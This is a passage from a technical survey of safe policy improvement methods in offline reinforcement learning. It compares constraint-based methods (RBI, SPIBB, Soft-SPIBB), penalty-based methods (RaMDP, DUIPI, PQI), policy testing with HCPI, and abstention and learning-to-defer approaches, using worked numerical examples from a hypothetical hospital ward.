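A simpler constraint does without counts. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus proposed Rerouted Behavior Improvement (RBI) in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It limits each new probability to a range around the old one:

c_min π_b(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max π_b(a|s)

If a state has N visits, an action appears about n = N·π_b(a|s) times, so the variance of its estimated value is proportional to 1/n. When the policy changes that action's probability, the variance of the resulting error in the estimated gain is proportional to (π − π_b)²/π_b for a fixed N. Dividing this expression by N gives the square of the action's term in the Soft-SPIBB constraint with uncertainty 1/√n. Both methods therefore limit the same source of error.

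RBI finds the best policy by giving every action its minimum share, then distributing the rest in descending order of estimated value, up to each action's maximum. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 in the four-action state, C gets 6%, B 60%, A 29% and D 5%. This policy's true value is 0.533. C has the highest estimate, but its share can rise by only 2 percentage points because π_b rarely chose it. Only the order of the estimates matters, so C would still get 6% if its estimate were 0.61 instead of 0.75.

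RBI's limits don't depend on N, which is its weakness for batch learning. If the log had a million visits with the same proportions, RBI would still cap B at 60%, while Soft-SPIBB with ε = 0.1 could move every patient to the best action. RBI would also permit the same relative changes in a state with only two visits as in one with thousands.

RBI is better suited to repeated updates with new data, because the allowed changes can accumulate. Sarafian and colleagues tested it this way on a choice between two actions with normally distributed rewards. RBI learned faster at first than a greedy rule or PPO when the better action had noisier rewards, because it did not commit early to the worse action. It was slightly slower when the better action was the less noisy one. Scholl and colleagues did not include RBI in their 2022 comparisons, so those results do not show how it compares with Soft-SPIBB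 on a fixed log.

### Penalising values instead of limiting the policy

All the methods above restrict which policies the learner may choose. Pessimistic methods instead allow any policy but lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. Scholl and colleagues use this distinction to classify safe policy improvement methods.

Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which dates back to 2016 work by Petrik and colleagues, subtracts κ/√n(s,a) from the estimated reward of each state-action pair and then plans as usual. Laroche and colleagues added the adjustable strength κ. In the four-action state, any κ between about 0.44 and 9.4 makes the method choose B for every patient, which gives a true value of 0.60. With a smaller κ, it always picks C. With a larger κ, it always picks A, only because A has six more observations than B.

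The penalty applies at every step, so it adds up in longer problems. Suppose a goal with reward 1 is ten steps away, each action on the route has 25 observations, and κ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the discounted reward is 0.60, but the ten discounted penalties of 0.1 total 0.80, so the route has a negative value. Nadjahi and colleagues observed this effect in 2019, when RaMDP's policies no longer headed for the goal once the penalty passed a certain strength.

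DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), a method from 2010, instead estimates how uncertain each action value is. It starts with the variances of the estimated transition probabilities and rewards and tracks how they affect the values of earlier decisions. The score of an action is

Q̂(s,a) − ξ · (estimated standard deviation of Q̂(s,a))

If the errors are normally distributed, ξ = 2.33 makes this a 99% lower bound. The calculation is approximate because it leaves out correlations between state-action pairs. Scholl and colleagues also had to stop DUIPI from choosing actions that never appear in the log. On Wet Chicken with a million steps, DUIPI's 1%-CVaR was 38.0 and its own lower bound was 37.6, both well above the results of the corrected Soft-SPIBB. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI only reproduced a deterministic version of the behaviour policy.

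*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQI, the pessimistic method in DPRL's experiments, under the name MBS-QI. If a state-action pair makes up less than a fraction b of the log, PQI sets its value to zero, the lowest possible value when rewards can't be negative. The learner then avoids that pair and any decision that mostly leads to such pairs.

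PQI's guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that rarely leaves the well-covered state-action pairs. This implies safety relative to π_b only if π_b itself rarely leaves them. If a pair needs 20 observations to count as well covered, the ward's behaviour policy leaves these pairs in 14% of visits to the four-action state, by choosing action C or D.

### Why penalties can reject a well-observed action

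A penalty can make an algorithm reject a well-observed action that leads to many rarely visited states, as in the forest problem of Sharma and colleagues. In the earlier example, 40 trips spread over 20 states, with two visits to each. If uncertainty is 1/√n, each state has an uncertainty of 0.71. RaMDP subtracts κ times this uncertainty in each state, so the average penalty is 0.71κ.

Some of the 20 estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the average is 0.71/√20 = 0.16, the same as for 40 observations of a single quantity. RaMDP's penalties all have the same sign and can't cancel, so its overall penalty is more than four times too large. PQI is even more pessimistic and treats all 20 states as having no value. The same branching into many states violated the assumption in Soft-SPIBB's proof.

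DUIPI largely avoids this problem because it combines variances instead of adding penalties. It weights each next state's variance by the square of its probability, here 1/400, so the 20 variances together contribute only a twentieth of one state's variance. SPIBB avoids the problem by following π_b in the rare states and using their average estimated value to evaluate the decision that leads there.

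### When a penalty does better

A penalty does better when π_b gives some probability to poor, rarely tried actions. In the four-action state, RaMDP with a suitable κ drops both C and D and earns 0.60, while Π_b-SPIBB with N∧ = 20 has to keep them and earns 0.548. A penalty also doesn't need π_b's probabilities. In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that PQI recovered the best policy in a small simulated problem more reliably than SPIBB did when SPIBB had to estimate π_b from the log.

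With little data, a constraint is usually safer than a penalty. If a state was visited three times, with a different action each time, a penalty lowers all three value estimates by the same amount, so the algorithm still picks whichever action happened to succeed. SPIBB keeps π_b in that state, and Soft-SPIBB with a small budget stays close to it.

The 2022 tests mostly fit this pattern. RaMDP had the best average on Wet Chicken and tied with DUIPI for the best on the random environments, but the constrained methods did better in their worst runs when data were scarce. With at least 100 trajectories on the random environments, DUIPI also did best in its worst runs. It did poorly on Wet Chicken with its tuned ξ of 0.5, which Scholl and colleagues attribute to trouble estimating the variance. The larger ξ in the million-step test gave much better results, so DUIPI's safety seems to depend heavily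 on the penalty's strength and the amount of logged data.

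## Abstention as an output, and the test before deployment

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB return a complete policy, so a user can't tell from a recommended action whether the log supported it or the method copied π_b. DPRL outputs DEFER instead of copying π_b. Other methods reward the learner for abstaining, learn whether a person or a program should act at each step, or withhold a new policy.

| Form of abstention | Value the learner gives it | Who acts | What the user sees |
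|---|---|---|---|
| Copied probabilities (SPIBB) | Estimated value of the copied actions | The program, by sampling | An ordinary action, with no sign of doubt |
| DEFER (DPRL) | None, because planning skips to the next decision point | Current decision-maker | A flag in that state |
| Third output "*" | Average of both options plus a bonus p | A person or the existing policy | "*", or a complete policy once the existing policy fills the gaps |
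| Learned choice of who acts | Estimated value of the person acting now, including later switches and a cost | Person or program, step by step | Who is in control |
| No new policy | None, because the method only compares a candidate with a floor | The old policy, everywhere | "No Solution Found" |

The value assigned to abstaining affects how often a method abstains. DPRL doesn't compare the values of deferring and acting, so it always acts in a state with a qualifying action. A learner that receives a bonus for outputting "*" abstains more as the bonus increases, and one that is penalized for using a person's time defers less as the penalty increases.

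### Information that never reaches the log

Suppose a ward treats an infection with tablets or injections. Half the patients can't keep tablets down, and the other half tend to miss appointments for injections. The doctors can tell which group a patient is in but don't record it, and they always choose the suitable treatment. The suitable treatment cures 80% of patients, and the unsuitable one cures 40%. The log then has a single state, in which each treatment was given to half the patients and cured 80% of those who received it.

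A program that copies these probabilities chooses each patient's treatment at random, so half the patients get the wrong treatment and the success rate falls to 60%, even though π(a|s) exactly equals π_b(a|s). Handing the decision back to the doctors keeps the rate at 80%.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) notes that the best decision depends on the treatment's effect given both the recorded features and what the human knows, but an algorithm usually has only the recorded features. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) uses deferral because health records may omit information that was crucial to a clinician's decision.

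A DEFER flag preserves this knowledge only in states where the method defers. In the example, at least one treatment will look as good as current practice, so with enough observations DPRL would recommend it for everyone and the success rate would again fall to 60%. Estimates from the log are right for the doctors' practice but far too high for always giving tablets, because the doctors gave tablets only to patients who could keep them down. To find the error, the ward would have to record whether each patient can keep tablets down or assign some treatments at random.

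The people who take over must also keep forming their own judgements. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that people who can't enforce their choice have little reason to state it or even think about it, and that their answers may become unreliable after an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them. In the paper's approach, the person acts without interference until the algorithm takes over. By contrast, when a DEFER flag comes up in the middle of a long automated treatment, a clinician may have to take over a case they have not been following.

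### Testing a candidate policy

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), published by Thomas and colleagues in 2015, tests a whole policy. It searches for one candidate on a fifth of the logged trajectories, favouring policies expected to pass the test, and uses the rest, the test set, to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is below a floor, usually the current policy's estimated performance, HCPI returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place.

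The test set shows how π_b performed, not the candidate. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each logged return by a weight:

weight = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

The product runs over all decisions in the trajectory. Trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than π_b get more weight, and those it would never produce get zero weight.

In the four-action state, the candidate "always B" gives every visit with action B a weight of 1/0.40 = 2.5 and all others a weight of 0. B succeeds in 24 of the 100 visits, so the average weighted return is 0.24 × 2.5 = 0.60, which is B's success rate. But each visit's weighted return is either 0 or 2.5, so the average is noisy. With 80 test visits in the same proportions, a t-test gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.40. This is below the floor of 0.52, so the ward keeps its old policy. The bound would reach the floor at about 480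 test visits, which requires a log of about 600 visits.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but would need about 1,800 test visits here. A t-test assumes the average is normally distributed. A bootstrap resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times to estimate how much their average varies. Only the concentration inequality gives a strict guarantee. In 100,000 trials on a distribution with a long upper tail, its 95% lower bound was never too high, while the bootstrap's was too high in about 5%, as intended.

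The 2015 experiments included Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to leave a valley. With 50 trajectories, the concentration inequality never allowed a change. It allowed improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the candidate was a mixture of the old policy and a new one. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy. In repeated rounds with new data, they wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a gridworld or an advertising task based on a company's data.

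Errors can accumulate when a user repeats the procedure. The original paper gave an upper bound of 2δ on the chance of at least one bad approval in k rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. The version in the repeated experiments also reuses old test data that influenced the choice of later candidates, so its strict guarantee holds only until the first policy change.

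*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the bootstrap version to a driving policy. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance on the same test data. The rule doesn't account for error in that estimate, so a bad candidate passes more easily when the estimate is too low. The 2015 experiments had the same weakness because their floor was also an estimate.

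### Why long horizons weaken the test

With more than one decision, the probability ratios multiply. Suppose the candidate always takes one action, and π_b takes that action with the same probability at every decision. A logged trajectory then has nonzero weight only if π_b took that action every time.

| Decisions | Matches in 10,000 trajectories, 40% agreement | Weight of a match | Matches in 10,000 trajectories, 90% agreement | Weight of a match |
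|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 102 | 98 | 5,905 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,537 | 3,487 | 2.9 |
| 20 | almost none | 91 million | 1,216 | 8.2 |

With ten decisions per trajectory and 40% agreement at each, a test set of 1,000 trajectories has about a 90% chance of containing none that match the candidate on all ten. The estimated performance is then 0, and even an excellent candidate fails. A single successful match raises the estimate to 9.5, although no policy can score above 1. The lower bound stays low because the estimate rests on one trajectory. Long horizons therefore tend to cause more unnecessary refusals than unsafe approvals.

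*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem by analogy with the curse of dimensionality. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how much the two policies differ. Yin and colleagues give examples of exponential variance in very simple finite-state problems. The 2018 paper avoids the long product by using the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, but these ratios are hard to estimate.

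Deferral makes a policy easier to test. The ratio is 1 at every decision the candidate leaves to π_b, so a policy that defers at nine of ten decisions and always takes B at the tenth has weights of 0 and 2.5, as in the single-decision example. The user also needs π_b's probabilities only for the tenth decision.

SPIBB's copied probabilities reduce the variance of the weights less when the policy differs from the behaviour policy in every state. Suppose all ten states look like the four-action state, and the policy uses B 86% of the time in each, as Π_b-SPIBB does with N∧ = 20. The variance is then about 970, compared with about 9,500 for always choosing B and 1.5 for the policy that defers in nine of the ten states.

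### Abstaining where good policies disagree

HCPI can reject a good change because the rest of the candidate policy is too uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni et al., October 2025, revised January 2026) lets a policy abstain for some people and decide for others. It covers a single decision between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The policy outputs 1, 0 or "*" (abstain), and the learner values abstaining at the average outcome of the two options plus a bonus p.

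If the options succeed 50% and 56% of the time for some group, abstaining with p = 0.05 counts as 0.53 + 0.05 = 0.58, which is more than the better option's 0.56. In general, abstaining pays when the options differ by less than 2p. The algorithm never estimates this difference for individual people. It compares whole policies from a class that the user chooses, such as all rules of the form "treat everyone above a certain age":

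1. Split the log in half. On the first half, find the rule with the highest estimated value, say "treat everyone over 50".
2. Keep every rule whose estimated value is nearly as high. The permitted gap is wider for rules that differ more from the best one, because the estimated difference is then noisier. Suppose the cut-offs from 44 to 58 remain.
3. Turn each remaining rule into one that outputs "*" wherever it disagrees with the best rule. The rule with cut-off 58 then abstains for patients between 50 and 58.
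4. On the second half, choose the abstaining rule with the highest estimated value, including the bonus for each "*".

Let V(π*) be the value of the best rule in the class and V⁽ᵖ⁾(π̃) the value of the chosen rule with its bonus. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

V(π*) − V⁽ᵖ⁾(π̃) ≤ ( d log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ) / ( p n κ² )

Here n is the number of people in the log and d measures how flexible the class of rules is. Everyone in the log must have had a probability of at least κ of receiving each of the two options. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound shrinks as 1/n, so four times the data cuts it to about a quarter. Without abstention, the usual rate is 1/√n, so four times the data only halves it.

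The faster rate comes from a trade-off between error and bonus. Let D be the largest share of people on whom two of the remaining rules disagree. Choosing the wrong rule increases the loss by at most about α√D/κ, where α shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but abstaining where the rules disagree gives a bonus of about pD/2. The bonus outweighs the possible error when D is large, and the possible error is small when D is small, so the net loss is greatest in between, at about α²/(2κ²p), which shrinks as 1/n.

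The comparison gives the abstaining policy a bonus that the best ordinary rule doesn't get. If a coin flip decides the deferred cases, the bonus doesn't reflect any actual gain, and the guaranteed rate returns to 1/√n. The bonus is justified if the person who takes these cases does better than a coin flip by at least p. The doctors who chose between tablets and injections beat a coin flip by 0.20.

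However, their log would violate one of the theorem's assumptions, because the doctors' choices depended on information the log doesn't contain. A randomised trial would meet that assumption, and clinicians could still use what they know about the deferred patients.

If the assignment probabilities are unknown, Sawarni and colleagues estimate both them and the expected outcomes. The bound depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so the fast rate still holds if each error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). They also show how to choose the bonus p when outcomes may have changed since the data were logged. For a policy that flips a coin when it abstains, guarding against a shift of up to 0.10 is equivalent to a bonus of 0.05.

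In simulations with p = 0.05, the abstaining policy beat the ordinary rule with the highest estimated value in most settings. The reported values include the bonus, so they don't show that patients would do better if a coin flip decided the deferred cases.

### Replacing "*" and testing the result

The safe version fills the gaps with an existing baseline policy and tests whether the result is an improvement:

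```
choose bonuses p₁ < … < p_k
split the log into a training part and a test part
for each bonus p, starting with the smallest:
    learn an abstaining policy from the training part
    replace every "*" with the baseline's decision
    compute a lower bound on the gain over the baseline
        from the test part, with error probability δ/k
    if the bound is above 0: return this policy
keep the baseline
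```

A larger bonus makes the candidate policy abstain more, which keeps it closer to the baseline. People for whom both policies choose the same option add neither gain nor noise to the estimate. A candidate that abstains more may therefore pass the test when one that abstains less fails. The algorithm returns the first candidate that passes, which isn't necessarily the best.

Unlike HCPI, this test estimates the gain over the baseline directly, so it also accounts for uncertainty about the baseline. For "always B" in the four-action state, such a test needs about 345 visits, compared with 480 for HCPI's t-test. But with five candidates, each test may use only a fifth of δ, which raises the number of visits needed to about 690. The bound also relies on a normal approximation, so the method is only semi-safe by Thomas and colleagues' definition.

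Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of HCPI and with a simpler approach that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. They used logs of 200 to 5,000 people, five bonuses from 0 to 0.20 and δ = 0.05. Over more than 2,000 runs, the abstaining method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With logs of at least 1,000 people, it found improvements more often than the others did, and its improvements were larger on average.

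With 500 people or fewer, the simpler approach did better, probably because the abstaining learner splits its training data again and divides δ among five tests. The simulations also suit abstention quite well, because the treatment's effect changes gradually from harmful to helpful, and the choice hardly matters for people in between. Every simulation used the same formula for this effect, so the results are weak evidence about less regular problems.

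The method handles only single decisions between two options, so the ward could not apply it directly to the four-action state. Sawarni and colleagues leave open how to handle continuous doses and how to design efficient algorithms for common policy classes such as decision trees.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, apply the idea of disagreement to sequences. Their learner considers all policies that fit an expert's demonstrations, follows one of them, and stops at the first state where a selected competitor would act differently. For deterministic policies, they prove that the learner rarely stops in the environment where it trained. In a changed environment, it performs almost as well as the expert until it stops, provided it has also seen which states the expert visits there. The method does not try to improve on the expert, and its guarantee ends when the learner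 stops, possibly in the middle of a treatment.

### Learning who should act

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start with a fixed program that a hospital wants to use on its patients. Regulation may prevent the hospital from retraining it, so their method, SLTD, leaves the program unchanged and uses a log of the hospital clinicians' decisions to learn when to hand decisions to them.

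At each step, SLTD compares deferring now with deferring one step later. It defers if

P( value if the program acts now < value if the clinician acts now − c ) > threshold

Both values assume the same mixture of program and clinician at all later steps. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so it already has an estimate of who will act later. The constant c is the cost of the clinician's time.

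SLTD estimates the probability by drawing many models of the environment that are plausible given the log, with separate transition probabilities for each time step. For example, if the program is worse by more than c in 30 of 100 models, the probability is 0.30, so SLTD defers at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.50.

A system that "defers when uncertain" is not necessarily cautious, because the threshold determines who decides when the evidence is unclear. When there is little data and c is small, the clinician and the program may each do better in about half the models. A threshold of 0.05 then leaves the decision to the clinician, much as SPIBB would keep π_b, while a threshold of 0.60 lets the program act.

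Even if the model were exact, the cost c could also make the combined system worse than the clinicians alone by up to c for each remaining decision. With c = 0.01 and 20 decisions, the total loss could be as much as 0.20.

Planning ahead lets SLTD defer before anything has gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues built a simulation with one bad state and a program whose earlier choices made it more likely to end up there. With c = 0, SLTD deferred at those earlier choices, while a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred once the bad state had arrived. The results in the December 2022 version of the paper were:

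| Task | Program alone | Clinician alone | SLTD | Share of decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, case I | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, case II | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The "clinician" in the diabetes task was another learned policy. The first HIV gain is within the margin of error, and both HIV results are estimates from records of patients who were not treated under the combined policy. Considering several models mattered a lot in the HIV tasks. Using only one sampled model lowered the value in case I from 14.8 to 9.3, but barely changed the values in the two simulations.

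SLTD can also show the clinician why it deferred. It splits the variance of the predicted outcome into a part due to uncertainty about the model, which more data could reduce, and a part due to chance in the environment. In one diabetes example, model uncertainty made up only about 1% of the variance, so more data would not have helped much. A high share of model uncertainty would be a reason to collect more data or consult other experts.

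Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train the program and the choice of who acts together. In each state, they estimate the total cost of giving control to the human or the machine:

cost(s, human) = control cost of the human + Σₐ π_human(a|s) q(s,a)

cost(s, machine) = control cost of the machine + Σₐ π_machine(a|s) q(s,a)

Here q(s,a) is the cost of action a plus all later costs under the same switching rule. The human or the program takes control, whichever has the lower total. The program can therefore specialise in situations that the human handles badly.

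Training starts with records of the human working alone and continues with the human and machine taking turns, because switching may change how the human behaves. In a simulated driving task, one simulated human overlooked other cars for a moment after taking control. The jointly trained system learned to keep the machine in control when a car was close, but a system with a fixed machine policy did not. In the two scenarios where switching didn't affect the human, the systems performed about equally well.

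The control penalties can reflect a preference for human control. The machine drove about 25% of the time when its control carried an extra penalty, compared with about 45% in a scenario without it. The scenarios also differed in what the machine could recognise, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Missing guarantees and limited staff

Neither method has a proof that the combined system is at least as good as π_b with probability 1 − δ, as Sharma and colleagues also note. SLTD's probabilities are only as accurate as its model of the environment, and its threshold applies to each state and step separately, not to the whole treatment. SLTD also assumes that clinicians act after a deferral as they did in the logged data.

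The second training stage of Straitouri and colleagues' method needs live interaction, which a batch setting rules out. They have not proved that the whole algorithm converges, and their theory assumes that the human's policy is known exactly. Their experiments used only simulated humans.

Recent work has not closed these gaps. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) cites SLTD as related sequential work but studies forecasting, where the choice of forecaster does not affect the quantity being forecast. In a hospital, the choice of who acts affects the patient's next state.

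A constant penalty per deferral is also unrealistic when few experts are available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to experts with limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a program defers ten cases an hour to a doctor who can handle six, twelve cases are waiting after three hours, and the next patient waits two hours. This delay is a problem if the hospital has cut staff because it expected the program to handle most cases, but not if clinicians still see every patient anyway.

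## Continuous states, where exact counts fail

Exact counts are useless when states consist of continuous measurements, because hardly any state occurs twice. Almost every logged state then has data on only one action, so Π_b-SPIBB cannot shift probability between actions and returns π_b in those states at every threshold.

Rounding the measurements helps only a little. Four measurements with ten levels each and nine possible actions give 90,000 state-action pairs, nine times the number of transitions in a log of 10,000. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that exact counts understate the evidence, because a neural network that learns from one state also changes its estimates for similar ones. Methods for continuous states therefore need a way to decide when two states are similar enough for evidence about one to count towards the other.

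### Counting similar states

A pseudo-count replaces n(s,a) with an estimate of how much relevant data the log contains. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues used a simple version based on the straight-line distance d between states:

ñ(s,a) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − d(s,sᵢ)), summed over the logged transitions with action a

If the log contains four uses of an action, at distances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 from the current state, they add 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 to the pseudo-count. The total is 1.7. DPRL's neighbour counts are similar, except that every state within the radius adds 1.

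This assumes that nearby states respond alike to the same action, and which states count as nearby depends on how the user scales the measurements. If two patients' blood pressures differ by 2 mmHg, none of one patient's data counts towards the other's when the unit is 1 mmHg, but almost all of it does when the unit is 100 mmHg. Irrelevant measurements can also make similar patients seem far apart. If two patients differ by 0.2 on each of four measurements, their distance is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. With 25 such measurements, the distance is 1 and the weight is 0, even if 21 of them are irrelevant to the treatment.

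The sum can also overstate the relevant evidence. Forty transitions at a distance of 0.8 give a pseudo-count of 8, the same as eight observations of the exact state, even though none of the forty comes from a patient much like the current one.

For images, distance is a poor guide, and a density model can take its place. Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to a state, and ρ′ the probability it would assign after seeing that state once more. The pseudo-count, which *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling* takes from 2016 work by Bellemare and colleagues, is

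ñ(s) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

With plain frequencies, the formula gives the ordinary count. For a state seen 4 times in 100, ρ = 4/100 and ρ′ = 5/101, which gives 4. A model that generalises also assigns some probability to states it has never seen, so their counts can be above zero. But the model may treat two video frames as similar because most pixels match, even if the few that differ show where the ball is.

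Later methods compress the state before counting. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the continuous space into a grid. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts labels from a learned codebook, to lose less information and reduce computation. It also notes that the hash function limits the accuracy of hash-based methods. Both papers use the counts to penalise rare actions, not to fall back on π_b.

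### Grouping states into cells

Clustering groups the logged states into cells and treats each cell as a single state, so the count-based methods can run unchanged. This assumes that an action has roughly the same effect everywhere in a cell.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example where this goes badly wrong. Two states share a cell, and the behaviour policy almost always takes the same action in both, so they look alike. An alternative action gives a reward of 2 in the common state and −2/ε in the rare one, which accounts for a share ε of visits. With ε = 0.05, the reward in the rare state is −40, so always taking the alternative gives an average reward of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 = −0.1.

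If the log contains 20 uses of the alternative in this cell, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 come from the common state. In that case, the alternative meets a threshold of 20 with an estimated value of 2. Merging the states therefore removes the threshold's protection in the rare state, where separate counts would show no observations of the alternative and SPIBB would keep π_b.

A longer log corrects the estimate only if π_b is the same in both states. If the doctors recognise the rare state and avoid the alternative there, every logged use of the alternative comes from the common state, and the average stays at 2 however much data the ward collects. The tablets and injections example had the same problem, but here the log did contain the missing information and the clustering removed it. Smaller cells reduce this risk, but each contains fewer observations.

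### SPIBB-DQN and the helicopter

SPIBB-DQN combines pseudo-counts with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict action values. For each logged transition from s to s′ with reward r, Laroche and colleagues train the network to match the target

y = r + γ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + γ W(s′) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum covers the rarely observed actions in s′, the maximum covers the well-observed ones, and W(s′) is again the total probability of the well-observed actions under π_b. If s′ is the four-action state, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and N∧ = 20, the target is 0.9 × (0.04 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.60) = 0.51. An ordinary DQN would use the highest estimate, C's 0.75, and get 0.68. With a finite number of states and exact values, repeated updates provably lead to the same values as Π_b-SPIBB, but the researchers have no such proof for a neural network with pseudo-counts.

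Their 2019 test used a simulated helicopter whose state is two positions and two velocities. Its nine actions apply backward, forward or no thrust along each of two axes. An episode ends when the helicopter leaves the area or flies too fast. Leaving the area earns a reward between −1 and 10, higher near a target corner, and flying too fast earns −1. The behaviour policy was a partly trained network that chose its actions with some randomness. The researchers generated 20 datasets each of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions and trained 15 policies on each dataset, giving 300 runs per threshold at each size.

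Plain DQN did clearly worse than the behaviour policy on average, and its 10%-CVaR was the worst possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the behaviour policy on the mean from N∧ = 1 and on the 10%-CVaR from N∧ = 8. In a preliminary test on a single log of 10,000 transitions, plain DQN produced very different policies depending only on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable from N∧ = 4. The fallback therefore also protects against variation between random seeds, which more data would not necessarily remove.

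Because 15 runs share each log, the worst 10% of the 300 runs, which is 30 runs, could come from as few as two unlucky logs. The figure of 8 is therefore less certain than if all 300 runs had used separate logs. That figure also doesn't transfer to other problems, since rescaling the measurements changes every pseudo-count. Laroche and colleagues chose a task where straight-line distance makes sense, and Nadjahi and colleagues used the same pseudo-counts for Soft-SPIBB's helicopter test.

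Pseudo-counts are also slow to compute. They took about 20 minutes for 10,000 transitions, and the time grows with the square of the log's size, so 30,000 would take about three hours. The finished policy must still compare every new state with the whole log.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble does not require a distance measure. The user trains several value networks on the same log from different random initial weights and treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that the networks give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce.

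The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. If every network fits the four logged results for action C, they will all predict about 0.75, although the true success rate is 0.30. Training each network on a randomly resampled copy of the log would help, because C's estimate would vary between networks with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Where the log contains no data, the predictions depend on how the networks extrapolate, and networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same way. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a common method that uses the lowest value in the ensemble often needs many networks to perform stably, and that increasing the differences between them improves the uncertainty estimates. More networks also require more computation.

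### The same uncertainty as a constraint and as a penalty

Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an ensemble to extend Soft-SPIBB to large state spaces. Their method is called deep-SPIBB. Each network in the ensemble learns to reproduce a random function on the logged states, and the networks' spread gives the uncertainty u(s) of a state. A separate network learns to imitate π_b. The uncertainty of an action is then

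u(s,a) = u(s) / √π_b(a|s)

With exact counts, this equals 1/√n(s,a). The four-action state has 100 visits, so u(s) = 0.1. Dividing by √0.04 gives action C an uncertainty of 0.5, which equals 1/√4.

Deep-SPIBB then applies Soft-SPIBB's budget, but with separate limits for training and for the finished policy. With a training budget of zero, the network learns the values of π_b, and the finished policy is a single improvement step from π_b. In tests on two Atari games, a low training budget and a higher final one generally worked best. This fits the earlier evidence for one-step improvement.

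The researchers compared a constraint with a penalty by giving both methods the same uncertainty estimates. They used five kinds of dataset in each of two small environments, with ten random seeds per kind. In Cartpole the learner balances a pole, and Catch is a simple game with image-like input. Deep-SPIBB, the constraint method, beat the penalty on all ten kinds of dataset with two budgets and on nine with one. On Atari games with 1% of the usual data, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as plain imitation, while the penalty never reached imitation's score.

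The two methods differ at their most cautious settings. Suppose the ensemble wrongly gives C an uncertainty of 0.05 instead of 0.5. C then has both the highest estimated value and the lowest uncertainty, so a penalty of any strength selects it, and the success rate is 0.30. The error also affects Deep-SPIBB, where a budget of 0.1 would raise C's share to 46% and lower the success rate to 0.448. But the user can reduce the budget, and at zero the policy returns to π_b, which has a success rate of 0.502. This requires a good imitation of π_b, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect to be easier to learn than uncertainty over a large state space.

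The experiments don't show that the ensemble was useful in hard problems. In the Atari game Seaquest, an estimate of 1/√π_b(a|s), which ignores how familiar the state is, beat an ensemble that took both state and action as input. The researchers suggest that state uncertainty either matters little there or is too poorly estimated to help. Deep-SPIBB clearly beat CQL on Cartpole, where uncertainty is easier to estimate, but did only about as well as CQL on Atari. The researchers reported average scores over seeds instead of the CVaR, so the results are weak evidence about safety. They note that earlier SPIBB papers found the penalty as good as Soft-SPIBB when the uncertainty estimates were good and the penalty's strength was well tuned.

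Deep-SPIBB has no safety theorem and works only with a finite set of actions. It also leaves open how to set the two budgets without access to the environment.

### Choosing between two policies at each step

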